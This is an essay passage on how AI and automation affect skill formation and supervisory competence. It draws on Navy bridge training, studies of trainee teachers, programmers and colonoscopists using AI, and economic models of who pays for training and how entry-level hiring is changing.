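The Navy cut the teaching for ships' officers while their work stayed much the same. In 2003 it ended the months-long classroom course for new surface warfare officers, who stand watch on the bridge and direct the ship. New officers instead went straight to their ships with a set of CD-ROMs, and the Navy expected them to study between duties and learn the rest from busy senior officers. The Navy later brought classroom teaching back in stages, and by 2017 new officers attended a basic course of about two months. An essay on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog still described that course as poor preparation for standing watch.

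In June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The second accident was a failed takeover, although no equipment had broken. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. While making the change on touch screens, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the other console as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The crew then slowed the ship, but the controls for its two propellers were not linked, so at first only one slowed and the ship swung towards the tanker.

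The crew noticed a problem at once but misread it, and made it worse while trying to recover. The Navy's report found that the senior officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between consoles. Some of the sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

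The link between the CD-ROMs and these events is weak, because the newest officers in 2017 had been through the restored course, the captains had trained before 2003, and the investigators also pointed to fatigue and overstretched crews. Better evidence on officers' basic skills came early in 2018, when the Navy tested 164 junior officers in ship simulators. Only 27 passed without concerns, and 29 gave the assessors significant concerns. Most knew the rules for avoiding collisions but had trouble applying them, particularly once another ship was dangerously close. Bainbridge's claim about use and feedback predicts this gap between knowing rules and applying them.

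The Navy responded with more demanding courses and repeated tests on the rules, with a pass mark of 90 percent, according to a Center for Maritime Strategy article. The article argues that the reforms teach officers to avoid risk, when warship officers need to learn to manage it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Need for Basic Ship Handling Instruction* (2021) recommends a course that starts with the forces acting on a ship and works up through berthing to complex manoeuvres.

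The Navy still favors short lessons. Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, its head of naval air forces, said that his staff had cut 49 training sessions of half an hour or more to about a minute each (Laird, 2025, *The Navy Air Boss's Vision for Developing Tomorrow's Naval Aviators*). A minute may be enough for a safety reminder, but the officers tested in 2018 already knew their rules, so shorter lessons would not have helped them.

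### Moral judgement as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that soldiers can lose moral skill as well as technical skill. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she starts from Aristotle's view that people learn moral judgement as they learn a craft, through repeated practice with guidance, until they can see what a new situation calls for. A soldier learns restraint by having to decide whether to fire, and by living with comrades and superiors who judge the decision.

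If autonomous weapons take over those decisions, soldiers get less of this practice. The military may still want a human supervisor who can veto an attack, but the value of that veto depends on the supervisor's judgement. This is Bainbridge's irony again, except that a bad moral judgement may not set off an alarm. The supervisor may never learn that the machine chose the wrong target, and so would also miss the feedback that teaches judgement.

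One reply is that combat is a bad place to learn moral skill, because practice under fear, anger or a desire for revenge can teach cruelty as easily as restraint. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers in those states do. Vallor's argument is compatible with some of this, because she holds that moral skill needs the right kind of practice and that technology could also help build it. Soldiers could rehearse hard cases in simulators with an instructor who makes them defend their choices.

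Arkin is arguing about who decides better today, though, while Vallor is arguing about who will be able to judge the machines later, so both could be right. Vallor's case is weak on evidence, because nobody has shown how much of a soldier's moral judgement comes from making decisions in war and how much from upbringing, law and discipline. If most of it comes from those other sources, automation would take away less than she fears.

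### Junior staff and AI planning

Many officers learn a more ordinary kind of judgement by planning. A junior officer on a planning staff works out distances, fuel and timings, guesses what the enemy might do, and watches a senior officer criticise the plan in detail. AI can now draft much of that work. Cheever expects it to provide "decision aids" while people keep the life-and-death decisions. Laird says pilots working with AI will need to be skilled at monitoring it, recognising its failures and stepping in, but he doesn't say where they will learn this.

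Armed forces have a reason to keep practising by hand that most offices lack, because an enemy will try to disable their automated systems. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. A military staff could likewise write some plans without AI and compare them with the AI's. This would take hours, but it would also give junior officers somebody to tell them where their own plans were wrong, which the CD-ROMs did not.

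## Teachers, programmers and doctors who train with AI

In work that depends on judgement, such as marking essays, usually no alarm sounds, so the person supervising has to notice that a plausible answer is wrong. Correcting the error is often easy, since a teacher who doubts a mark can reread the essay. Casner's airline pilots had the opposite problem: they noticed nearly every instrument fault but made mistakes afterwards.

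Mistakes of judgement also produce little feedback. Pupils seldom complain about marks that are too high, so a teacher who accepts generous marks may never find out. Doctors can miss subtle errors too. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers about clinical cases from an AI language model. The figure doesn't show how doctors who trained before AI would have done on the same cases.

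### What trainee teachers hand over

AI can now draft lesson plans, write worksheets and tests, mark pupils' work and comment on it, and trainee teachers already use it for much of this. Nyaaba, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI as a Learning Buddy and Teaching Assistant*, surveyed 167 trainees in Ghana, who used AI to get explanations and examples for themselves and to plan lessons and design assessments. In *From Prompts to Practice*, about three quarters of 103 trainees on school placements had used chatbots for planning. Only 13 percent of those invited replied, and keen users may have been more likely to do so.

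A trainee who plans a lesson has to guess what the class already knows, where it will get stuck and how long each activity will take, and teaching the lesson shows which guesses were wrong. Similarly, a teacher who has marked a few hundred essays knows the common mistakes and what an average essay for that age looks like. This knowledge is a sort of internal model, built from pupils' work instead of a cursor's movements, and the teacher needs it to see when a program has marked an essay badly.

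Trainee teachers seem to need some teaching competence before AI is much use to them. Gabriel (2026) interviewed trainees and analysed lesson plans they had written with and without AI. The trainees used AI mainly for ideas, structure and speed, but setting aims and adapting a lesson to a particular class still depended on what they already knew about teaching. In *Scaffolding AI-Integrated lesson planning*, 137 trainees wrote only 203 prompts, about one and a half each. Before they had guidance, they were weak at combining their subject, teaching methods and the technology.

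The weaknesses in an AI's lesson plan can be hard to see. *Analyzing the effect of ChatGPT on lesson plan development* (Edraga, 2026) includes two plans for a Grade 7 lesson on adjectives in the Philippines, one by an AI and one by a trainee. The AI's plan opens with a picture of a park and includes a ten-question worksheet. The trainee's plan opens with a picture of the market in the pupils' neighbourhood and has them write about a favourite place in their town. Nothing in the AI's plan is wrong, so a teacher would have to know the class and have some idea of what a better opening looks like to want to change it.

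### Planning with and without AI

Edraga asked 16 third-year trainees to plan the same lesson and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Three specialists scored the plans on five-point scales without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT plans scored higher on organisation (4.6 against 4.2) and depth (4.7 against 4.3) but lower on creativity (4.1 against 4.5). There was no significant difference in how well the plans fitted the curriculum. Edraga didn't test the trainees again without ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't show what they learned.

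Ghaithi and colleagues randomly assigned 40 Omani trainees to prepare with or without ChatGPT. Those who had it did better in teaching demonstrations and written reflections. But ChatGPT had helped them prepare, so the result doesn't show whether they had become better teachers or were just better prepared.

Pupils may do just as well with AI lesson plans as with teachers' plans. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a small classroom study in which the test scores of pupils taught from ChatGPT's plans rose from 38.4 to 61.2, while those of pupils taught from teachers' plans rose from 34.0 to 55.3. A school where new teachers rely on AI plans may therefore see no bad results to alert it, at least while the plans are sound.

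Few researchers test trainees again after taking the AI away. Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *Effects of Gen AI in Enhancing Pre-service Teachers' Instructional Design Competency*, did so with 30 students of chemistry teaching in Shanghai. Everyone first planned a lesson without AI. A week later, a randomly chosen half planned a second lesson with an AI planning tool while the others planned theirs without it. After another week, everyone planned a third lesson without AI.

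Experts scored the AI group's second plans 76.41 on average and the other group's 63.28. On the third lesson, when the AI group no longer had the tool, the averages were 74.63 and 66.26, so it kept nearly two thirds of its lead. This is direct evidence that AI can help people learn to plan.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence is also shaky. The groups' first plans did not differ significantly (p = .12), but with 15 people in each group, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap on the third lesson was about 1.1 standard deviations. If the AI group was already ahead at the start, about half of its final lead may not have come from using AI. The figures for the second lesson are also inconsistent, because an effect as large as the one reported should have a far smaller p-value.

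The trainees had also taken a course on lesson design beforehand, so they had already learned to plan, and they used the AI for only one lesson. The experts scored the trainees' own plans, not their ability to find weaknesses in someone else's.

Marking has been studied even less. No published experiment seems to have followed trainees who mark with AI and then had them mark alone, or hidden wrong marks among correct ones to see who notices them.

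### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who wrote code regularly, most of them for more than six years. The participants had to learn Trio, a library (ready-made code that programmers build on) for making a program do several things at once. None had used it before, so they were experienced programmers but beginners at this particular skill.

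They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. A random half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution if they asked. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and appeared at every level of experience. It was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin regard debugging as crucial for telling when AI-written code is wrong, so these questions are the part of the quiz closest to a test of supervision. They think the programmers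 without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The AI did not save a significant amount of time either, although everyone who had it finished and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask the AI.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the AI.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
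|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

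The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the twelve in the last three about 69 percent. So those who made an effort to understand learned about as much as the people without AI.

These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of using the AI, so those who asked about concepts may simply be better learners. The two programmers in the last row let the AI write the code and still understood it best. This counts against the view that people must do the work by hand, but two people are too few to make it a serious objection.

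The experiment has other limits. It lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to delegate to the AI, though many workplaces do the same. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that responds only when prompted, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that write code with little prompting. It was also difficult to keep people from using AI. In an early trial run, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the next run about a quarter did so after a warning.

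Programmers' own accounts are more positive. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. Of these, 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, and 37 percent described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Developers also said they had learned new skills, but the survey didn't test them. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developers. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, says that people perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI".

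### Experienced doctors and colonoscopies

Skill decay can only happen to people who were once good at a task, so programmers who never learned Trio could not show it. The best-known study of AI and skill decay concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now draw a box round suspicious spots as they appear on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

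Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations doctors did without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. Because of chance variation, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

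The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The study therefore provides evidence about losing a skill, but it does not test people who never acquired it.

The doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone with 28 years' experience to lose an ability, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off. If so, they were more like Parasuraman's gauge-watchers, who had the skill but stopped applying it.

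The centres had also become busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as often happens after an unusually good spell. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

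*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only this one study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began. The table compares the Norwegian and Polish results.

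| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whatever its type, but the Norwegian doctors showed no significant change once they no longer had AI. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same at the end as at the start, after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

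The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days at the last measurement, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A lapse of attention would end that way, whereas a lost skill would probably take some practice to recover.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and doctors at that stage would normally be improving, so ordinary learning might have hidden some of that loss. All of them had also learned the basics before the study.

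*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a third study, in which Okumura and others followed doctors at a single centre for three years. Their detection rate without AI did not fall, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study included no beginners, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. The editorial wrongly says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, since the Polish study included none.

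### Doctors who trained with AI from the start

The Polish study doesn't cover never-skilling, medical writers' term for failing to develop a skill in the first place. *AI In Dental Education* doesn't apply the term to students who are merely bad at prompting or sceptical of AI. It holds dental schools responsible, because a school that promotes students whose performance depends on AI may itself be producing never-skilled graduates.

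*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how a trainee surgeon traditionally handles a complicated fracture. The trainee reads the scans, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then critiques. If an AI immediately supplies the fracture type and the options for fixing it, the trainee may become "highly proficient at verifying an answer without learning how to generate one".

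Someone in favour of training supervisors directly might reply that verifying is the job, and that there would be little to worry about if trainees became proficient at it. The paper argues that when a patient doesn't resemble the ones the AI learned from, the only way to check a recommendation is to work out an alternative. Shen and Tamkin's quiz supports this a little, because the programmers who had AI trailed the others most at finding errors.

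Yet the nearest thing to a test of never-skilling in medicine found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six new doctors in Kraków, each of whom had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to finish training. Three trained with the box-drawing software and three without. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then did alone, without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5 against 7.1 percent), and seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel.

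The study had 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so a five-point gap between two groups of three could easily come from which doctors were in each group.

The trainees also still did most of the work, steering the camera and searching the bowel themselves while the software used a box to mark what they might have missed. Orzeszko and colleagues compare the software to a second observer and think its frequent alerts taught the trainees to look more thoroughly. AI that read the whole recording and reported the result would give trainees much less practice, and nobody has tested doctors who trained that way.

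### What separates tutoring from doing the work

Other medical trials have found that AI can speed up learning. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to assess breast ultrasound scans. Afterwards, those who had studied alone scored 38, those who had studied with diagnostic software scored 52, and those taught face to face by an expert scored 54. With about four people in each group, the last two scores are practically equal.

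In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, 45 first-year residents studied for an hour a day with textbooks, with ChatGPT alone, or with ChatGPT plus a weekly session in which a senior doctor helped them evaluate and correct its answers. The third group did best, even though the weekly session replaced an hour of private study. Those residents were practising supervision, guided by a doctor who knew when the AI was wrong.

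The clearest comparison comes from school mathematics. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists trials that tested learners without AI afterwards, including one with 839 Turkish high-school students. According to Belshaw's summary in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (2026), students with unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 did better in practice sessions, but once they lost access, they did worse in exams than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that tutored them instead of giving them answers, and mostly avoided the harm. Both groups studied the same subject, so the difference lay in how the AI helped.

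In the cases that went badly, including the Turkish students with unrestricted access and the programmers who had the chatbot write everything, learners passed on the AI's answers. In most of the cases that went well, learners had to work something out, could get it wrong, and soon learned whether they had. This is close to Bainbridge's claim that knowledge develops through use and feedback. A good AI tutor gives learners both, and the feedback may come faster than it does in ordinary work.

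When trainees see the AI's answer may matter less than how much effort they put in. The two programmers with the best quiz scores saw the answer first and then questioned it, and the Shanghai trainees may have learned from seeing good plans. Studying an AI's work closely can also make people more critical of it. In *Pre-service Teacher Perceptions of ChatGPT for Lesson Plan Generation*, trainee teachers thought less of ChatGPT's plans after a guided analysis of them.

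Beginners may also need a different kind of help from more experienced people. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a learner with no mental framework becomes redundant or even disruptive once the learner has one. The Norwegian results fit that pattern, since AI improved the less experienced doctors' detection and made no measurable difference for the others. Keeping AI away from beginners altogether could therefore deprive them of some useful teaching.

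*Flight rules for clinical AI* nevertheless suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict AI in patient care until trainees have basic competence. That seems sensible for tools that deliver a finished diagnosis, but the evidence for restricting tools that respond to a trainee's own attempt is weak. *Teaching Teachers in the Age of AI* describes a compromise for lesson planning, in which criticism from AI is one of several checkpoints while trainees gradually take more responsibility.

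Schools and hospitals have to test people without the tools they allow in training, preferably some time later. In the trial in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), programming students had a short lesson on using AI to learn, which improved their prompting. About six weeks later, they answered questions with pencil and paper in a supervised exam. Competitive programming has a similar check. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice website that can't enforce a ban on AI, and linked them to contests that ban it and supervise entrants in person. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in skill, and Yao's results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit those who add AI to their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute for practice.

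Employers rarely have a measure like this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the systems now tracking AI at work record how people use the skills they already have, but largely miss whether the next generation is acquiring any. A manager who timed Shen and Tamkin's programmers would have found that, among those using AI, the four who had it write everything were the fastest.

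## Who pays for practice: the economics of passing on skill

A manager who sees that trainees finish fastest when AI does everything has little reason to stop them. The firm gets the extra speed now, while the missing skill will matter years later, perhaps at another firm. So practice can disappear even in workplaces where everyone agrees it matters.

### How routine work paid for training

The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why firms are reluctant to teach general skills, which workers can take elsewhere. A rival that has spent nothing on training can hire the worker away by offering a higher salary. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes how employers avoided this loss by giving juniors work that earned money while they learned, so that the firm recovered the cost of training before they could leave. A law firm, for example, can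 bill a new associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

Suppose a trainee costs a firm $60,000 a year in salary and $30,000 in senior people's time, and does routine work worth $100,000. The firm comes out $10,000 ahead even if she leaves after a year. If a machine can do the same work for $5,000, her work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and a year of training costs it $85,000. The firm can recover that only if she stays for less pay than she could earn elsewhere, which she has no reason to do.

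Garicano and Rayo model this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. Their trainees can't pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for it. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo describes AI's effect on the bargain as a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The floor is the level a trainee must reach before she adds anything to what AI does alone. The ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. In the model, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ceiling is more than e (about 2.718) times the floor.

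A simplified version of the bargain shows where that number comes from. The trainee works unpaid but can leave at any moment and earn whatever she can already produce. She stays only if full skill at the end is worth the wait, so the master must hold back enough knowledge to keep her. If a fully trained person produces Y a year, the interest rate is r and training lasts T years, the trainee's yearly output can be at most Y × e^(−r × years left). The master keeps that output, and its total value, discounted to the start of training, is at most Y × T × e^(−rT).

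Longer training gives the master more years of the trainee's work, but the trainee starts at a lower level. The master earns the most when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the interest rate. At 10 percent interest, that is ten years, and the trainee starts out producing 1/e, or 37 percent, of a trained person's output. AI does no harm while it can only replace work below that level. If it can replace work up to 60 percent, training has to start there, lasts about five years, and earns the master a sixth less. At 90 percent, training lasts one year and earns the master three quarters less. AI can make up the loss if it also raises Y, the output of a trained person.

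This model fits law and finance better than flying or medicine, where rules largely determine how long training lasts. In the model, the trainee's work is also only a way to pay for training, so she would learn just as well without doing it if somebody else paid.

### Ide's model: who learns from whom

Garicano and Rayo follow one master and one trainee, while Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, studies a whole economy. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026, first version 2025) shows that automation can raise output immediately but leave later generations worse off, even if it removes no entry-level jobs.

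People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are all alike and have no money. Experts differ in skill, which others can see but can learn only by working alongside them. Each expert runs one project made up of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of these tasks better than novices, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. At the end of the period, each novice has the same skill as the expert she worked for.

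There are as many novices as experts. If every project needs more than one novice, there are too few for every expert to hire, and only the better experts can afford to. Each of these experts passes on their skill to more than one novice, so average skill rises from one generation to the next.

Ide's charts use a project of 2.7 tasks, of which machines do 1, so each working expert hires 1.7 novices. The best 59 percent of experts (1 divided by 1.7) train the whole next generation. If machines take over another 0.5 tasks, each expert hires only 1.2 novices, and the best 83 percent of experts do the training. Every novice still has a job, but some now learn from experts who were not good enough to hire anyone before.

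Output after t periods, compared with what it would have been without the new automation, is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt)

Here m and h are the productivity of machines and novices, Δ is the amount of work newly automated, and θ measures how far the best experts stand out from the rest. The first term is the gain from using better machines, the second is the gain from weaker experts starting to produce, and the third is the loss from slower learning, which compounds every period. Ide sets m/h to 2, Δ to 0.5 and θ to 0.5, so the formula becomes 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^t.

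| Periods after the new automation | Output, compared with no new automation | Experts' skill, compared with no new automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher | The same |
| 1 | 41% higher | 16% lower |
| 2 | 19% higher | 29% lower |
| 3 | About the same | 41% lower |
| 4 | 16% lower | 50% lower |

Skill keeps growing in this example, but by about 10 percent a period instead of 30. If each period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, the economy is better off for nearly thirty years, about as long as a company takes to lose its last hand-trained supervisor. But the discounted total of all future output is more than a sixth lower.

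Novices would pay to train with one of the best experts, but they have no savings, they can't borrow because a lender can't repossess a skill, and their wages can't fall below zero. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores most of what the novice would have gained, and what that novice would later have taught others. Society loses overall only if it gives enough weight to the future for these later losses to outweigh the early gains from automation.

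The loss can also disappear for other reasons. If machines save experts enough time to run two projects with 1.2 novices each, every expert trains 2.4 people instead of 1.7, and skill spreads faster than before. Ide thinks this requires machines that are much better than novices and that free the expert's attention. New kinds of work for novices have the same effect. Automating tasks that taught novices nothing does not reduce skill, and an expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better. But if projects come to need less than one novice each, growth stops and some novices find no expert to learn from.

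Ide's strongest assumption is that a novice picks up all of an expert's skill by working next to her, whatever the work is. On that view, people need access to good experts more than they need practice by hand. Some evidence supports this. In one study Ide cites, younger engineers at a large American company who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. He also cites evidence that economists who graduate in a weak job market start at lower-ranked institutions and publish less for years afterwards. But he acknowledges that nobody has yet shown systematically that AI moves beginners to weaker mentors, and AI tutors might pass on some of the skill that the model reserves for human experts.

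### The dispute over entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence that beginners are already losing places comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed group is therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

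Employment of young workers has fallen mostly because firms have hired fewer of them, not because firms have dismissed them. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks, and employment is steady or rising where AI assists. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from books and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on what people learn through practice and mentoring. One would expect this pattern if AI had replaced the work that used to pay for training.

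Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and they list reasons for doubt. Exposed and unexposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Adjusting for education also shrinks the gap, by about half according to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name*, and the remaining difference is only weakly significant.

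Others blame remote work for the fall in entry-level employment. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a study of job postings and new hires in four countries, in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do (a correlation of 0.7). Remote work also makes juniors more expensive to train. So if remote work is the cause, beginners are still losing places because they cost more to train.

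A third explanation is the business cycle. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) found that falling employment in computing, finance and professional services was consistent with a correction after very strong hiring following the pandemic. A study cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that postings for junior and senior jobs in AI-exposed occupations have declined roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

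Evidence from other countries is just as divided. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14 percent fall in full-time employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, from about 279,000 people to 239,000. But the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on the young. Their hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell proportionally slightly more, from 10.2 to 8.9 percent. In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in those AI could most easily replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

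Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed even though she isn't learning to program.

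AI probably explains part of the American gap, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is largest where AI replaces tasks. Nobody can say how much of it AI explains. The cause matters for training because hiring should recover if it fell with the business cycle, but will not if it fell because a machine is cheaper.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers asked to imagine tasks that needed judgement were less willing to do so than those asked to imagine standardised tasks, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers also expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise, because firms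 would need them to supervise the AI. These are questionnaire answers, not hiring decisions, but the standardised tasks that managers are readiest to hand over are the ones on which beginners have usually started.

### How large a reserve of skill?

Employers who accept that practice costs money still have to decide how much of it to pay for. Gan and Gan offer a way to work this out for people who check an automated system's output. The organisation has to know how much skill it needs when its automated check fails, how fast that skill fades, and how long it takes to train more people.

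Take an exam board that uses a program to find wrongly marked essays. If the program stops working, the board wants its human markers to catch 80 percent of the wrong marks by themselves while questioning no more than 10 percent of the correct ones. The index d′ combines the two figures:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0.84 for 80 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent, so the markers need a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Gan and Gan square this to get 4.51, because in their model the squared d′ values of separate pieces of evidence add up. People with no special training would manage a d′ of perhaps 0.5, or 0.25 when squared, so training and practice have to supply the other 4.26.

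That is the skill the board needs throughout the failure. Suppose markers who no longer mark by hand lose 5 percent of it a month, and a new marker takes seven months to train. The board then has to get through the month of the failure and the six after it with the people it already has. The formula is

reserve = skill needed ÷ q^(L − 1)

where q is the share of skill that survives each month and L is the number of months before new training helps. Here the reserve is 4.26 ÷ 0.95^6, or 5.79. In practical terms, the markers must be able to catch 88 percent of the errors on the day the program fails. If they could catch only 80 percent that day, they would be down to about 71 percent six months later.

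The board needs a smaller reserve if it already has trainees on the way, or if marking by hand during the failure keeps people's skills up. It could also cut the reserve by about two fifths by letting markers question 20 percent of the correct marks, but this would require more rechecking. If it can delay the results until the program works again, it needs no reserve.

The board can find the missing numbers by hiding known errors among sound essays, testing the same markers more than once, and looking up how long past trainees took. But a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct marks is barely large enough to distinguish two markers, and far too small to detect a month's loss of skill. Hidden errors, like those planted in Engelhardt's course, also include only the kinds that somebody thought of.

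### Remedies, and who pays for them

Every remedy puts the cost on somebody, and often not on the person who pays first.

| Remedy | Who pays at first | Who probably pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Required practice hours | Every employer in the industry | Customers, through higher prices |
| A shared training fund | Every employer, whether or not it trains anyone | Customers, and workers through lower pay |
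| Liability for failures | The employer where the failure happens | Customers and insurers |
| Simulator time in working hours | The employer that offers it | The same employer, if the trainee leaves |
| Subsidies for junior posts | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Lower pay for some years after training | The trainee | The trainee |

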